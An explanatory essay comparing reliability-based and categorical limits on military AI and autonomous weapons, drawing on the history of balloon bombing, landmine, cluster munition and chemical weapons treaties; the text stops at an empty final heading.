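# Reliability-based and categorical limits on military AI, and how long each lasts

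## What is the difference between a reliability-based limit and a categorical one?

Armed forces use AI software and machines to process intelligence, plan operations, propose targets and, in some cases, carry out attacks. Governments, companies and campaigners have sought limits on some of these uses, and their reasons fall into two broad kinds. A reliability-based limit applies until the technology works well enough. For example, a defence ministry might bar its forces from using a drone that picks its own targets because the drone too often mistakes farm trucks for army trucks. Engineers could end that restriction by fixing the drone. A categorical limit applies however well the technology works. Another ministry might bar the same drone because it believes that no machine should decide to kill a person, and making the drone more accurate would not remove that objection.

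The rule about trucks is a reliability-based limit. Its justification is a technical shortcoming, such as a high error rate, so fixing the shortcoming removes the justification. A categorical limit restricts a weapon or a use however well it performs.

The distinction matters in practice because the technology keeps improving. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Rosert and Sauer warned fellow supporters of a ban about their favourite argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. They thought the argument was true but saw a "possible expiration date" on it. Whether categorical limits last longer is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from older weapons treaties.

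### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. No definition is universally accepted (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026), but this one is close to the most cited, which comes from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. Sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal. The system compares the reading with a generalized "target profile", such as the signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

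A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The ICRC considers a landmine that explodes under a footstep a rudimentary autonomous weapon, so the history of landmine treaties is directly relevant to the present debate. Among more sophisticated weapons, Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, gives Israel's Harpy, which loiters over an area and attacks radars without human supervision, as probably the best existing example. Software that only recommends targets to a person falls outside the definition, though it is military AI and makes errors of its own. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates and rules should name particular systems and applications because a criticism of one often does not apply to another.

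Autonomous weapons come under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Three of its duties recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

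The ICRC gives examples of how a machine could fail at distinction. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look like one about to fire it. A weapon set to strike the utility trucks that enemy troops have taken over may strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Proportionality raises a different difficulty, because the commander has to weigh harm against advantage before knowing which object will set off the strike.

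Humanitarian law also prohibits any weapon that is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. This rule already works like a reliability-based limit, because it prohibits a weapon too erratic to aim but does not prohibit a later version that soldiers can aim. Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. If they prevail, more autonomous weapons could become lawful as the machines improve, without anyone amending a treaty.

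The ICRC holds that existing law already requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that they cannot hand that judgment to a machine process, however accurate. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the related phrase "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires people to understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. A nominal "human in the loop" does not meet this standard. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) sets a higher bar. The person must understand how the system is behaving, follow it as it operates, be able to interrupt it if it errs, and bear responsibility for the result.

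Governments disagree about how much human control they have agreed to require. Diplomats in Geneva now prefer the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Turkey stated in a United Nations transcript that such wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Hepworth and colleagues object to meaningful human control from a military perspective. They think it assumes a machine with little autonomy and an operator who micromanages it, and they would replace control with command.

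The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which was adopted on 10 October 1980 and entered into force in 1983. It aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or affect civilians indiscriminately, according to the UN disarmament office's page *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. The convention contains only general provisions. Separate protocols contain the restrictions on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms, and a state that joins must accept at least two protocols, as the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* explains.

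CCW members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. At the November 2026 review conference, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that they left the instrument's content and legal status open.

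### The reason for a limit and the wording of it

People often call a limit "technical" or "moral" without saying whether they mean its ground (the reason its supporters give) or its form (what its text forbids). Either kind of ground can go with either kind of form, which gives four combinations.

| | Conditional form | Categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical ground** | Mines must self-destruct | The ban on anti-personnel landmines |
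| **Principled ground** | A duty to keep "appropriate" human judgment over force | The ban on blinding laser weapons |

Both landmine rules respond to the complaint that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from children and go on killing after the fighting ends. The 1996 CCW protocol addressed this partly by limiting how long some mines could stay active, which gave engineers a standard to design to. The 1997 treaty prohibited every mine designed to explode when a person comes near or touches it, whatever its technical features, so engineers cannot make such a mine legal by improving it.

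The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. The objection was never that they malfunctioned, so a laser that blinds more reliably is, if anything, more objectionable.

The duty to keep "appropriate" human judgment is the hardest of the four to classify, because it can rest on a principle and still loosen as machines improve. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) holds that moral responsibility for using force cannot pass to a machine. In a joint project, the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) likewise asked how humans could keep their role in decisions to use force "regardless of the sophistication of the technology". But the word "appropriate" lets the amount of judgment vary with the weapon, the target and the place. A commander whose system has become very predictable can argue that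 less supervision is now appropriate, and the wording does not rule that out.

The table simplifies, because few real limits have a single ground. Campaigners against landmines, for example, spoke of "carnage" as well as of mines that cannot discriminate. Public opinion doesn't divide neatly between the two kinds of limit either. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and measured how strongly they rejected, on principle, machines making life-and-death decisions. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses in every country. Stronger rejection on principle went with lower support mainly for that use, and had little bearing on support for the other five. Jungherr and colleagues also cite earlier work in which some people's opposition to autonomous weapons depended on how effective they expected the weapons to be.

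### The improvement test

The improvement test asks whether a limit, or the argument for it, would still stand if the technology no longer made the errors complained of. Let *p* be a system's failure rate, here the share of its attacks that hit something it should not have hit. A limit can then take one of three shapes:

- With a fixed reliability threshold *t*, a stated maximum failure rate, the limit applies while *p* > *t*.
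- With a human benchmark, it applies while the machine's *p* is higher than the *p* of people doing the same job.
- A categorical limit applies at every value of *p*, because *p* does not appear in it.

A reliability-based limit might prohibit any system that makes wrongful strikes in more than 1% of its attacks. A system with a 5% failure rate would make about 50 wrongful strikes in 1,000 attacks, where the threshold allows 10, so the limit would apply. If the developer reduced the failure rate to 0.5%, or about 5 wrongful strikes per 1,000 attacks, the limit would no longer apply. The threshold could instead be the failure rate of human soldiers. If soldiers fail 2% of the time, the limit would end once the system's rate fell to 2%, when it would still be making about 20 wrongful strikes per 1,000 attacks. If soldiers fail 0.2% of the time, even the improved system would remain prohibited.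 A categorical limit would apply regardless of the failure rate, even if it were zero.

A weakness of thresholds is that they limit the rate of wrongful strikes but not the total. An army that trusts its improved system may use it ten times as often, and 10,000 attacks at an error rate of 0.5% produce the same 50 wrongful strikes as before. Legislators can then lower *t*, but they have to win the argument again, against people who can point to a system that met the old standard.

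The test can give different results for a limit's wording and for the reason behind it. The wording of the landmine ban still applies however much mines improve, but the original objection is somewhat weaker against a mine that reliably switches itself off. For a requirement of "appropriate" human judgment, the argument survives such improvements but the wording may not. So when Rosert and Sauer call human dignity the "more durable" basis for a ban on autonomous weapons, their claim is about the argument and doesn't imply that a treaty based on dignity would keep its members.

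A technical ground might also last indefinitely if nobody can fix the fault. Rosert and Sauer thought that the concept of "civilian" depended too much on context for anyone to translate it into software, at least with current and foreseeable computing. If *p* can never fall below *t*, a reliability-based limit is permanent in practice. Its supporters are then relying on a forecast that engineers will not solve the problem, which is risky while engineers are making progress.

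### Why "categorical" does not mean "moral"

Someone who cares only about consequences can have good reasons to want a rule without exceptions. One is that such a rule is easier to enforce. An inspector only has to find a stock of forbidden mines to establish a violation, but enforcing a failure rate requires test data, most of which the owner controls. Exceptions for "safe" versions would also encourage every army to declare its own version safe. The ICRC argues more modestly that specific prohibitions and restrictions offer "clarity and legal certainty", since governments interpret the general duties differently.

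The policing argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for mines. Sauer points out that nobody can inspect a weapon from outside and tell how far it depends on human input. A software change could allow a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval to attack without it. A categorical ban on autonomy would therefore need some other means of verification, and would lose part of the simplicity that makes such bans appealing elsewhere.

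Other consequence-based objections grow stronger as the technology improves. Rosert and Sauer list arms races and escalation among the concerns about autonomous weapons. States have more reason to race for a weapon that works well, so the arms-race objection passes the improvement test even though it does not claim that the weapon is wrong in itself.

### What it means for a limit to last

Durability is how far a limit keeps its legal force, its membership and its observance under pressure from better technology, new threats or war. A limit can keep one of these and lose another. Legal force means that the rule still binds the states that accepted it. Membership is how many states accept it and which ones. According to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, the convention had 128 parties in March 2025, but only 111 had accepted the protocol on blinding lasers and 107 the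 amended protocol on mines. Observance is whether armed forces follow the rule. A ban can appear perfectly observed only because no army has the weapon.

The improvement test isolates the effect of better technology, which puts the most pressure on limits with a technical basis. A changed threat can also lead a government to abandon a limit, even when the limit's text and the reasons for it are unchanged. A government that fears invasion may decide that keeping the limit has become too risky. Several European states have left the landmine ban over the threat from Russia, without arguing that mines had become harmless.

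Redefining a rule's terms leaves the rule in place but narrows what it covers. Sauer recounts that in the early CCW talks, some governments tried to class defensive guns such as the Phalanx, which can fire at incoming missiles without human input, as "automatic" to keep them out of a debate about "autonomous" weapons. Hepworth and colleagues note that China publicly supported a ban in 2018 but attached technologically and logically implausible criteria to it. Such a ban could be categorical in form and cover nothing. The *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, records a worry that adding "identify" to "select and engage" in the text being drafted in Geneva would narrow the definition. A weapon might then escape the rules if a human had identified the target.

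Open violation is the most direct pressure on a limit, and whether the limit lasts depends on how other states respond. If they treat the violation as a breach and punish it, the limit may keep its legal force and its members. If they start to copy it, the treaty can stay in force and keep all its parties even as compliance collapses.

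## What became of weapons limits that rested on technical shortcomings?

Governments have based weapons limits on technical shortcomings since at least 1899. Some of these limits came to permit the weapon once engineers had improved it enough to meet the standard. Governments dropped other standards because their weapons did not meet them, and some limits lapsed while the original shortcoming remained.

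### Bombs from balloons

In 1899, delegates to the first Hague Peace Conference were ready to permanently ban dropping explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an ordnance officer in the American delegation, persuaded them to make the ban temporary. He argued that armies should not bomb from the balloons of the day because nobody could steer them, so the bombs would fall by chance on soldiers and civilians alike. But he thought a later aircraft might be able to drop explosives on the decisive point of a battlefield at the decisive moment, which could shorten battles and save lives. He did not want the powers to renounce such a weapon before anyone had built it.

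*Declaration (IV,1)* (1899) banned attacks from balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. That wording was broad enough to cover aeroplanes, which did not yet exist. The ban applied only in wars between parties, and it stopped applying as soon as a state outside the agreement joined the fighting. Any party could leave on a year's notice.

The five-year prohibition expired before the powers met again. The Russo-Japanese War delayed the second conference until 1907, according to the encyclopedia article *Hague Convention*. That conference extended the prohibition until the end of a third. By then pilots could steer airships, and support had shrunk. Britain and the United States signed the extension, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. The third conference never met because the First World War broke out, so the extension never formally expired.

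The agreement made no difference to the First World War. Germany, France and Russia had not joined it, so it did not bind even Britain. A German Zeppelin bombed Liège in August 1914, and airships began raiding English towns in January 1915. British and French aircraft bombed targets in Germany. By 1918 German air raids had killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

Crozier's forecast had come half true. Aircraft could now be steered and could carry heavy loads, but their crews still bombed very inaccurately, and Zeppelins flying at night sometimes missed the intended city altogether. The limit had stopped working even though the inaccuracy that justified it remained. Aircraft had become useful weapons anyway, and several powers preferred to keep them.

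The ban would probably have failed even without an expiry date. A permanent ban with the same clause about outsiders would also have stopped binding anyone in 1914, and the conference's declaration against asphyxiating gas, which had no expiry date, also failed. But the five-year term made governments reconsider the ban in 1907, when Germany and France had their own airships.

### Mines that switch themselves off

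The CCW's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, sets numerical limits on how long some landmines may stay active.

The standards rely on two mechanisms. The first is self-destruction, in which a device in the mine automatically destroys it. The second is self-deactivation, in which a component the mine needs to work, such as a battery, runs out permanently. This is the back-up, and should leave the mine unable to fire if it fails to self-destruct. Under the protocol's Technical Annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With both mechanisms combined, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days.

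If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, the limits allow up to 1,000 to remain after 30 days and up to 10 to still be live after 120. If the full 10% fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable 99% of them to meet the second limit (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). If only 1% fail, a back-up that works nine times in ten is enough. In the worst permitted case, about 990 dead mines and 10 live ones would be left in the ground, and a farmer who found one could not tell whether it was live.

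The figures are compulsory for anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, rocket or artillery. For anti-personnel mines laid by hand, an army can either meet the same figures or use long-lived mines inside a marked and fenced area, post soldiers to monitor it, and clear the mines before leaving. The protocol therefore allows human supervision to substitute for a reliable mechanism. But an army no longer has to supervise the area if an enemy attack drives it out, which may be when civilians most need a fence. For anti-vehicle mines delivered from a distance, the protocol gives no failure rate and requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

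A clause let governments with old stocks postpone compliance for up to nine years after the protocol took effect in December 1998. Belarus made a declaration under that clause in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

In this case the technology could meet the standard, since the United States already had scatterable mines with timers and batteries when diplomats wrote the annex. Performance in the field is less certain. The annex requires governments to design and build mines to reach the figures, but it prescribes no test, and governments report on their own compliance. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a thousand also takes a great many trials. A mine that meets the standard is lawful under the protocol. Many governments found that unacceptable, and their objection led to the outright ban of 1997.

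### The American 1% rule for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Critics object that civilians may be in that area, and that duds, which fail to explode on landing, can kill whoever disturbs them years later. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that unexploded US submunitions had killed at least 25 US military personnel in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army attributed 16 of those deaths to improper handling.

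In May 2008, as other governments were completing a treaty to ban cluster munitions, the State Department official Stephen Mull said that the United States preferred "technological fixes". The following month, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy built on that idea. It required 99% of submunitions to explode on contact by 2018, according to the Pentagon announcement *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (DVIDS, 2008). Through 2018, a senior commander had to approve each use of cluster munitions that fell short of that standard. After that, US forces could not use them at all, and nobody could waive the requirement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019).

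The Los Angeles Times reported in *Policy on cluster bombs decried* that human rights advocates called the search for a safer cluster bomb misguided and likely to fail. The rule also addressed only half of their complaint, because a munition whose submunitions all exploded would have met the standard no matter how wide an area it covered.

The M26 rocket shows what the threshold would have meant in practice. Each rocket carries 644 submunitions and a full launcher holds 12 rockets, so one salvo scatters 7,728. Reported failure rates vary widely. According to the Congressional Research Service, manufacturers gave rates of 2% to 5% for submunitions in general, while mine clearance specialists frequently reported 10% to 30%. Soft ground, vegetation, temperature and the age of the submunition all affect the rate. For the M26 itself, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on cluster munitions,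 lists a failure rate of 5%. GAO reported 23% for rockets cooled to −25°F in tests, and cautioned that rates in combat might differ.

| Failure rate | Where the rate comes from | Duds from one salvo of 7,728 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The 2008 US standard | about 77 |
| 5% | Human Rights Watch's table for the M26 | about 386 |
| 16% | An example from within the clearance specialists' range | about 1,236 |
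| 23% | GAO's figure for chilled M26 rockets | about 1,777 |

Even a 1% failure rate leaves many duds at the scale of a war. In Iraq in 2003, at least two US artillery units reported firing a combined 1,014 M26 rockets, with 653,016 submunitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munition Questions and Answers* (2006). At a 1% failure rate, those rockets alone would have left about 6,500 duds.

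The Army had been trying to achieve a dud rate below 1% even before Gates signed the policy. It gave up on a submunition warhead for its new guided rocket mainly because engineers could not meet that goal, StrategyPage reported in *No More Unguided MLRS Rockets* (2006). The replacement warhead contains about 160,000 tungsten fragments and no submunitions, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. The rocket was therefore no longer a cluster munition when DOT&E found that it met the dud-rate requirement. It also met the Army's effectiveness requirements in 10 of 12 test missions, and the Army approved it for full production in April 2015.

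One compliant rocket could not replace the whole stockpile. On 30 November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan indefinitely delayed the ban on older cluster munitions, as Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) reported. In his memorandum, Shanahan cited a changed security environment, adversaries with more advanced weapons, and years of underspending on replacements. Commanders could use the old munitions in extreme situations, and the Pentagon would keep them until it had enough better ones.

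The 1% figure remained a standard for new purchases. Munitions that missed it could still qualify if they had features to reduce the danger from duds, such as a system that disarmed or destroyed them within 15 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster Munition Policy*. Ryan Boone, an analyst quoted in CSBA's *Pentagon Eases Restrictions on Cluster Munitions*, defended the change as a stopgap, saying that keeping the old rule would have created a "self-imposed capability gap".

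The Pentagon dropped the deadline because the old munitions had not become safe and it thought it might need them anyway. The memorandum did not claim that they were safe. The two reasons are hard to separate. The standard might have survived if there had been more money for replacements, or if the Pentagon had been less worried about war and more willing to accept a gap in capability. Fear of war could have ended a categorical policy too, but a rule that depends on engineers meeting a deadline can also fail when they are late, and the delay gave the Pentagon an additional reason to abandon this one.

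US law separately restricts exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, but this rule has been just as easy to set aside. A president can override it by declaring a transfer vital to US security and notifying Congress. President Biden did so for at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024.

In August 2026 Türkiye asked for permission to send Ukraine more than 10 million old submunitions, including those in 2,524 M26 rockets, according to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026). If 10% of the submunitions failed, they would leave about a million duds. A State Department official wrote that the US government was prepared to authorize the transfer. bne IntelliNews reported in *Ankara 'incompetence' exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine* that Congress had not formally objected within the 15 days allowed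 and that talks on the sale were continuing.

American forces have not used cluster munitions since a strike in Yemen in 2009, but the government has kept the right to. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for using an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) pointed out that this is the reasoning behind a ban. US policy, by contrast, treats the weapon as legitimate and only some versions of it as too unreliable.

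### A ban with one exception

The governments that met in Dublin in May 2008 shared the American concern about duds, but their Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, development, production, transfer and stockpiling of the weapon rather than setting a permitted failure rate.

Several governments sought exemptions during the negotiations. Campaigners challenged them to show that any particular model was accurate and reliable enough to avoid excessive harm to civilians, as Human Rights Watch (2025) recalled. This moved the burden of proof to the governments that wanted to keep the weapon. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and other explosives, had found in the field that about 10% of submunitions failed to explode on impact and that 25% of those with a self-destruct mechanism did not work as intended.

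The treaty exempts one type of munition, which must meet five conditions. It must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and engage a single target, and have both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The treaty requires all five, although the Congressional Research Service's loose summary suggests that either target detection or self-destruction is enough.

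The convention's conditions do not include a maximum failure rate. An M26 rocket could not qualify even if all 644 of its submunitions exploded every time, because it carries too many and they are not designed to detect individual targets. The ban is therefore almost categorical, though the reasons for it are largely technical. Improving the fuzes does not make a banned munition legal, although redesigning the whole weapon can.

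The exemption allows a simple autonomous weapon, since a sensor-fuzed submunition detects a vehicle and attacks it without further human input. In 2008 the negotiators treated that ability as a protection for civilians, because it meant fewer explosives over a smaller area.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions had 112 parties in September 2026. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), monitors have confirmed no use, production or transfer of cluster munitions by any party since it joined, and 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. The one dispute about that record concerns Germany, which Basmaci and Chappell argue in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* broke its obligations by letting American cluster munitions cross its territory on the way to Ukraine.

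Much of this good record reflects which countries joined the treaty. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and none of them is a party. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the 18 countries that produce the weapon or reserve the right to are also outside the treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025. The United States has not joined either, yet it has not used them since 2009, so a party's abstention does not prove that the treaty restrained it. The destroyed stockpiles are better evidence, because a government that wanted the option of using its munitions would have kept them.

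The convention lost a member for the first time on 6 March 2025, when Lithuania's withdrawal took effect. Lithuania cited the threat from Russia and did not claim that cluster munitions had become more reliable. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that 47 countries formally condemned the decision. The withdrawal was lawful because the 2008 treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice, although a party at war has to wait, as a release carried by Common Dreams (2024) noted. Under the balloon declaration, by contrast, a widening war could end every party's obligations at once. The 2008 treaty's wartime restriction did not apply to Lithuania, which left in anticipation of a war.

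### What can be said for thresholds

Supporters of thresholds can point to the rocket with tungsten fragments. The United States was never going to sign the convention, but a dud-rate standard still pushed its army towards this weapon, which leaves no submunitions behind. US officials also argue that without cluster munitions, most armies would fire more massed artillery and rockets, which would probably destroy more infrastructure. If that is right, a cluster munition with fewer duds might do less harm than a ban. The argument depends on what armies would use instead, and it is weaker where guided weapons are available.

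Thresholds can also attract governments that refuse bans. The United Nations counts 107 parties to Amended Protocol II, including China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, none of which has joined the ban on anti-personnel mines. Without a rule about self-destruction, these states would probably have had no specific treaty limit on how long their mines stayed active.

The same approach failed for cluster munitions. After the Dublin treaty, CCW members worked on a separate protocol for states that would not accept a ban. A United Nations copy of the draft shows that it exempted munitions that met the terms of a technical annex, and asked governments to keep their failure rate as low as possible. Members could not agree on it in November 2011. Even among the holdouts, China, Russia and South Korea said that they could not afford to replace all their submunitions with more reliable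 ones.

A threshold also defines what manufacturers may sell. By 2025 the United States had not bought cluster munitions for almost two decades, according to Basmaci and Chappell. That September the Pentagon awarded an Israeli state-owned company a contract worth up to $829.1 million for the XM1208, an artillery shell with nine submunitions. In December the Army began looking for American sources able to make 30,000 cluster munitions a year. With nine submunitions each, a year's output would contain 270,000, and at a 1% failure rate about 2,700 would be duds if the Army fired them all. Under the 2017 policy, any cluster munitions the Pentagon buys are supposed to meet that standard.

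## Why has the ban on chemical weapons outlasted changes in the weapons?

The 1899 Hague conference that banned bombing from balloons for five years also banned a weapon that no army yet had. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* prohibited projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It had no expiry date and made no exception for improved gas shells. Armies have broken the ban many times, and governments have rewritten it twice, but it still exists and covers far more than it originally did.

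Alfred Thayer Mahan, the American naval delegate, opposed the declaration for much the same reason William Crozier opposed a permanent ban on bombing from the air. He argued that nobody had properly tested a gas shell, so the delegates could not know whether it would cause needless suffering or decide battles quickly. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too. He also found it illogical to forbid choking soldiers with gas when a navy could lawfully sink a ship at midnight and drown hundreds of sailors.

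Crozier won his argument, but Mahan did not. Twenty-seven countries signed the gas declaration, according to *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons*. The United States never signed, and a UK government treaty paper (1907) records that Britain joined only in August 1907. Gas may have been easier to ban than bombing because it resembled poison, which the laws of war already prohibited. The legal note in *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the declaration as an application of that older rule.

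The declaration's wording proved too narrow. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French lines. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could argue that it had complied with the wording. That argument soon stopped mattering because both sides went on to fire gas shells. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people and injured around a million others.

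After the war, governments set out to write a broader ban on gas, but military experts at the Washington Conference of 1921–22 advised against it. According to *Addressing Chemical Weapons*, they argued that ordinary explosives also give off noxious gases, that nobody could supervise all chemical research, and that states that obeyed a ban would be vulnerable to those that cheated. The diplomats included a ban in their treaty anyway, but France did not ratify the treaty and it never took effect.

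The Geneva Protocol of 1925 adopted similar language, prohibiting the use in war of asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of similar liquids, materials and devices. It does not mention projectiles, so the argument about cylinders did not apply. But it prohibited only use, and governments could go on making and storing gas. Many, including Britain and France, also joined with reservations that the protocol bound them only toward other parties and would stop binding them if an enemy used gas first. For these states the protocol was in effect a promise not to use gas first, and each had a reason to keep a stockpile in case another state broke that promise.

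### The case for humane gas

In the same year the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane published *Callinicus*, a short book in defence of chemical warfare. Haldane had fought in the war and nearly suffocated more than once, and he considered a septic shell wound far worse. His main argument was that anyone who wanted fewer deaths should prefer mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, to shells. The gas killed one man for every forty it put out of action, while shells killed one for every three.

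Haldane argued against a categorical ban on the basis of performance. He compared a forbidden weapon with the permitted one it would replace, and asked why the law should favour the deadlier of the two. If the figures were right, the claim that gas is cruel was a poor reason for banning gas in particular.

The figures had limits, though. Mustard gas killed one in forty among soldiers who mostly had masks, training and medical care, which civilians in a bombed city would have lacked. Armies also used gas alongside shells, often to drive men out of shelter, so gas may have contributed to some of the deaths that Haldane attributed to shells. The ratio also covered only one chemical, and in the late 1930s German chemists discovered tabun and sarin, nerve agents that kill in far smaller doses. A treaty that permitted gas because it rarely killed would have needed rewriting within fifteen years.

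Other advocates drew on Mahan and argued that gas had not yet shown what it could do. According to the disarmament website The Trench, they blamed its poor record on the wind, crude methods of release and inaccurate artillery, and noted that newer agents such as lewisite had arrived too late for the war. They also cited its success in colonial campaigns, usually without mentioning that the victims had little protection and could not retaliate with gas. This argument is hard to reconcile with Haldane's, because a gas powerful enough to be decisive might not spare 39 people out of 40.

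The humane argument succeeded politically only in the United States, where the army's Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry and veterans' groups campaigned against the Geneva Protocol. The Senate set it aside in 1926, and the country did not ratify it until 1975. The argument failed in Europe, where France, Italy, the Soviet Union, Germany and Britain had all ratified by 1930. Their citizens worried about aircraft dropping gas on cities, and casualty figures from the trenches did not reassure them. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the gas lobby also undermined its own case. American chemical companies wanted tariffs against German competitors, so they exaggerated what an enemy's gas could do, which helped convince the public that gas was uniquely terrible.

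### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, removed the limits that the reservations had placed on the Geneva Protocol. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, as quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*. They cannot attach reservations to its articles, so they may not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. They must also destroy any chemical weapons they have, and the treaty set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check that they do.

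The drafters had to decide what counted as a chemical weapon. A list of forbidden substances would have covered too much, because waterworks need chlorine and factories make plastics from chemicals that once killed soldiers. It would also have covered too little, because chemists could always invent something that was not on it. The drafters relied instead on what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, which works in three steps:

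1. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals through its action on life processes. It does not matter where the chemical came from or how anyone made it.
2. Every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. These purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement.
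3. The types and quantities must fit the stated purpose.

A city may legally keep 20 tonnes of chlorine to treat its drinking water. If the army takes one tonne of it and fills barrels to drop from a helicopter, that tonne is a chemical weapon, though its chemistry has not changed. The quantity held can also expose a false excuse. A defence laboratory may keep a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but it doesn't need ten tonnes for that.

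The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. People often mistake these lists for the ban itself, but a chemical on no schedule is still a weapon if somebody intends to poison people with it.

This definition is the main legal reason that the ban has kept up with advances in chemistry. In terms of the improvement test, the definition contains no measure of performance, so a gas that kills fewer people, acts faster or drifts less is as illegal as chlorine. The drawback is that the definition depends on intention, which inspectors can't measure the way they can measure a chemical. Sauer raises much the same difficulty about telling from outside how autonomous a weapon is.

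The Novichok nerve agents show how the criterion applies to a new substance. Soviet chemists developed them in secret from the 1970s, and none was on the schedules when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018. The agent still counted as a chemical weapon, because murder is not a permitted purpose. The members added Novichok agents to the schedules in November 2019, the first chemicals they had ever added. Nine months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that resembled the new entries but was not among them. The definition covered this agent too.

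Incapacitating agents were a harder case because their supporters could argue that they were for law enforcement, a purpose the convention permits. In October 2002, armed Chechen militants held more than 800 people in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to the anaesthetic fentanyl, intended to put people to sleep, and then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. That is roughly one in seven, a far higher death rate than Haldane's one in forty. Russia treated the operation as law enforcement.

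In December 2021 the convention's members voted, by 85 to 10 with 33 abstentions, that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. The main objection was technical: nobody can control how much each person in a room inhales, and a release that sedates a large adult near the door may stop the breathing of a child beside the vent. The members ruled out the aerosols altogether rather than set an acceptable death rate for manufacturers to meet, so a technical objection again led to a categorical limit. The decision is an interpretation of the convention rather than an amendment, and Russia was among those that voted against it.

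### Why armies mostly refrained

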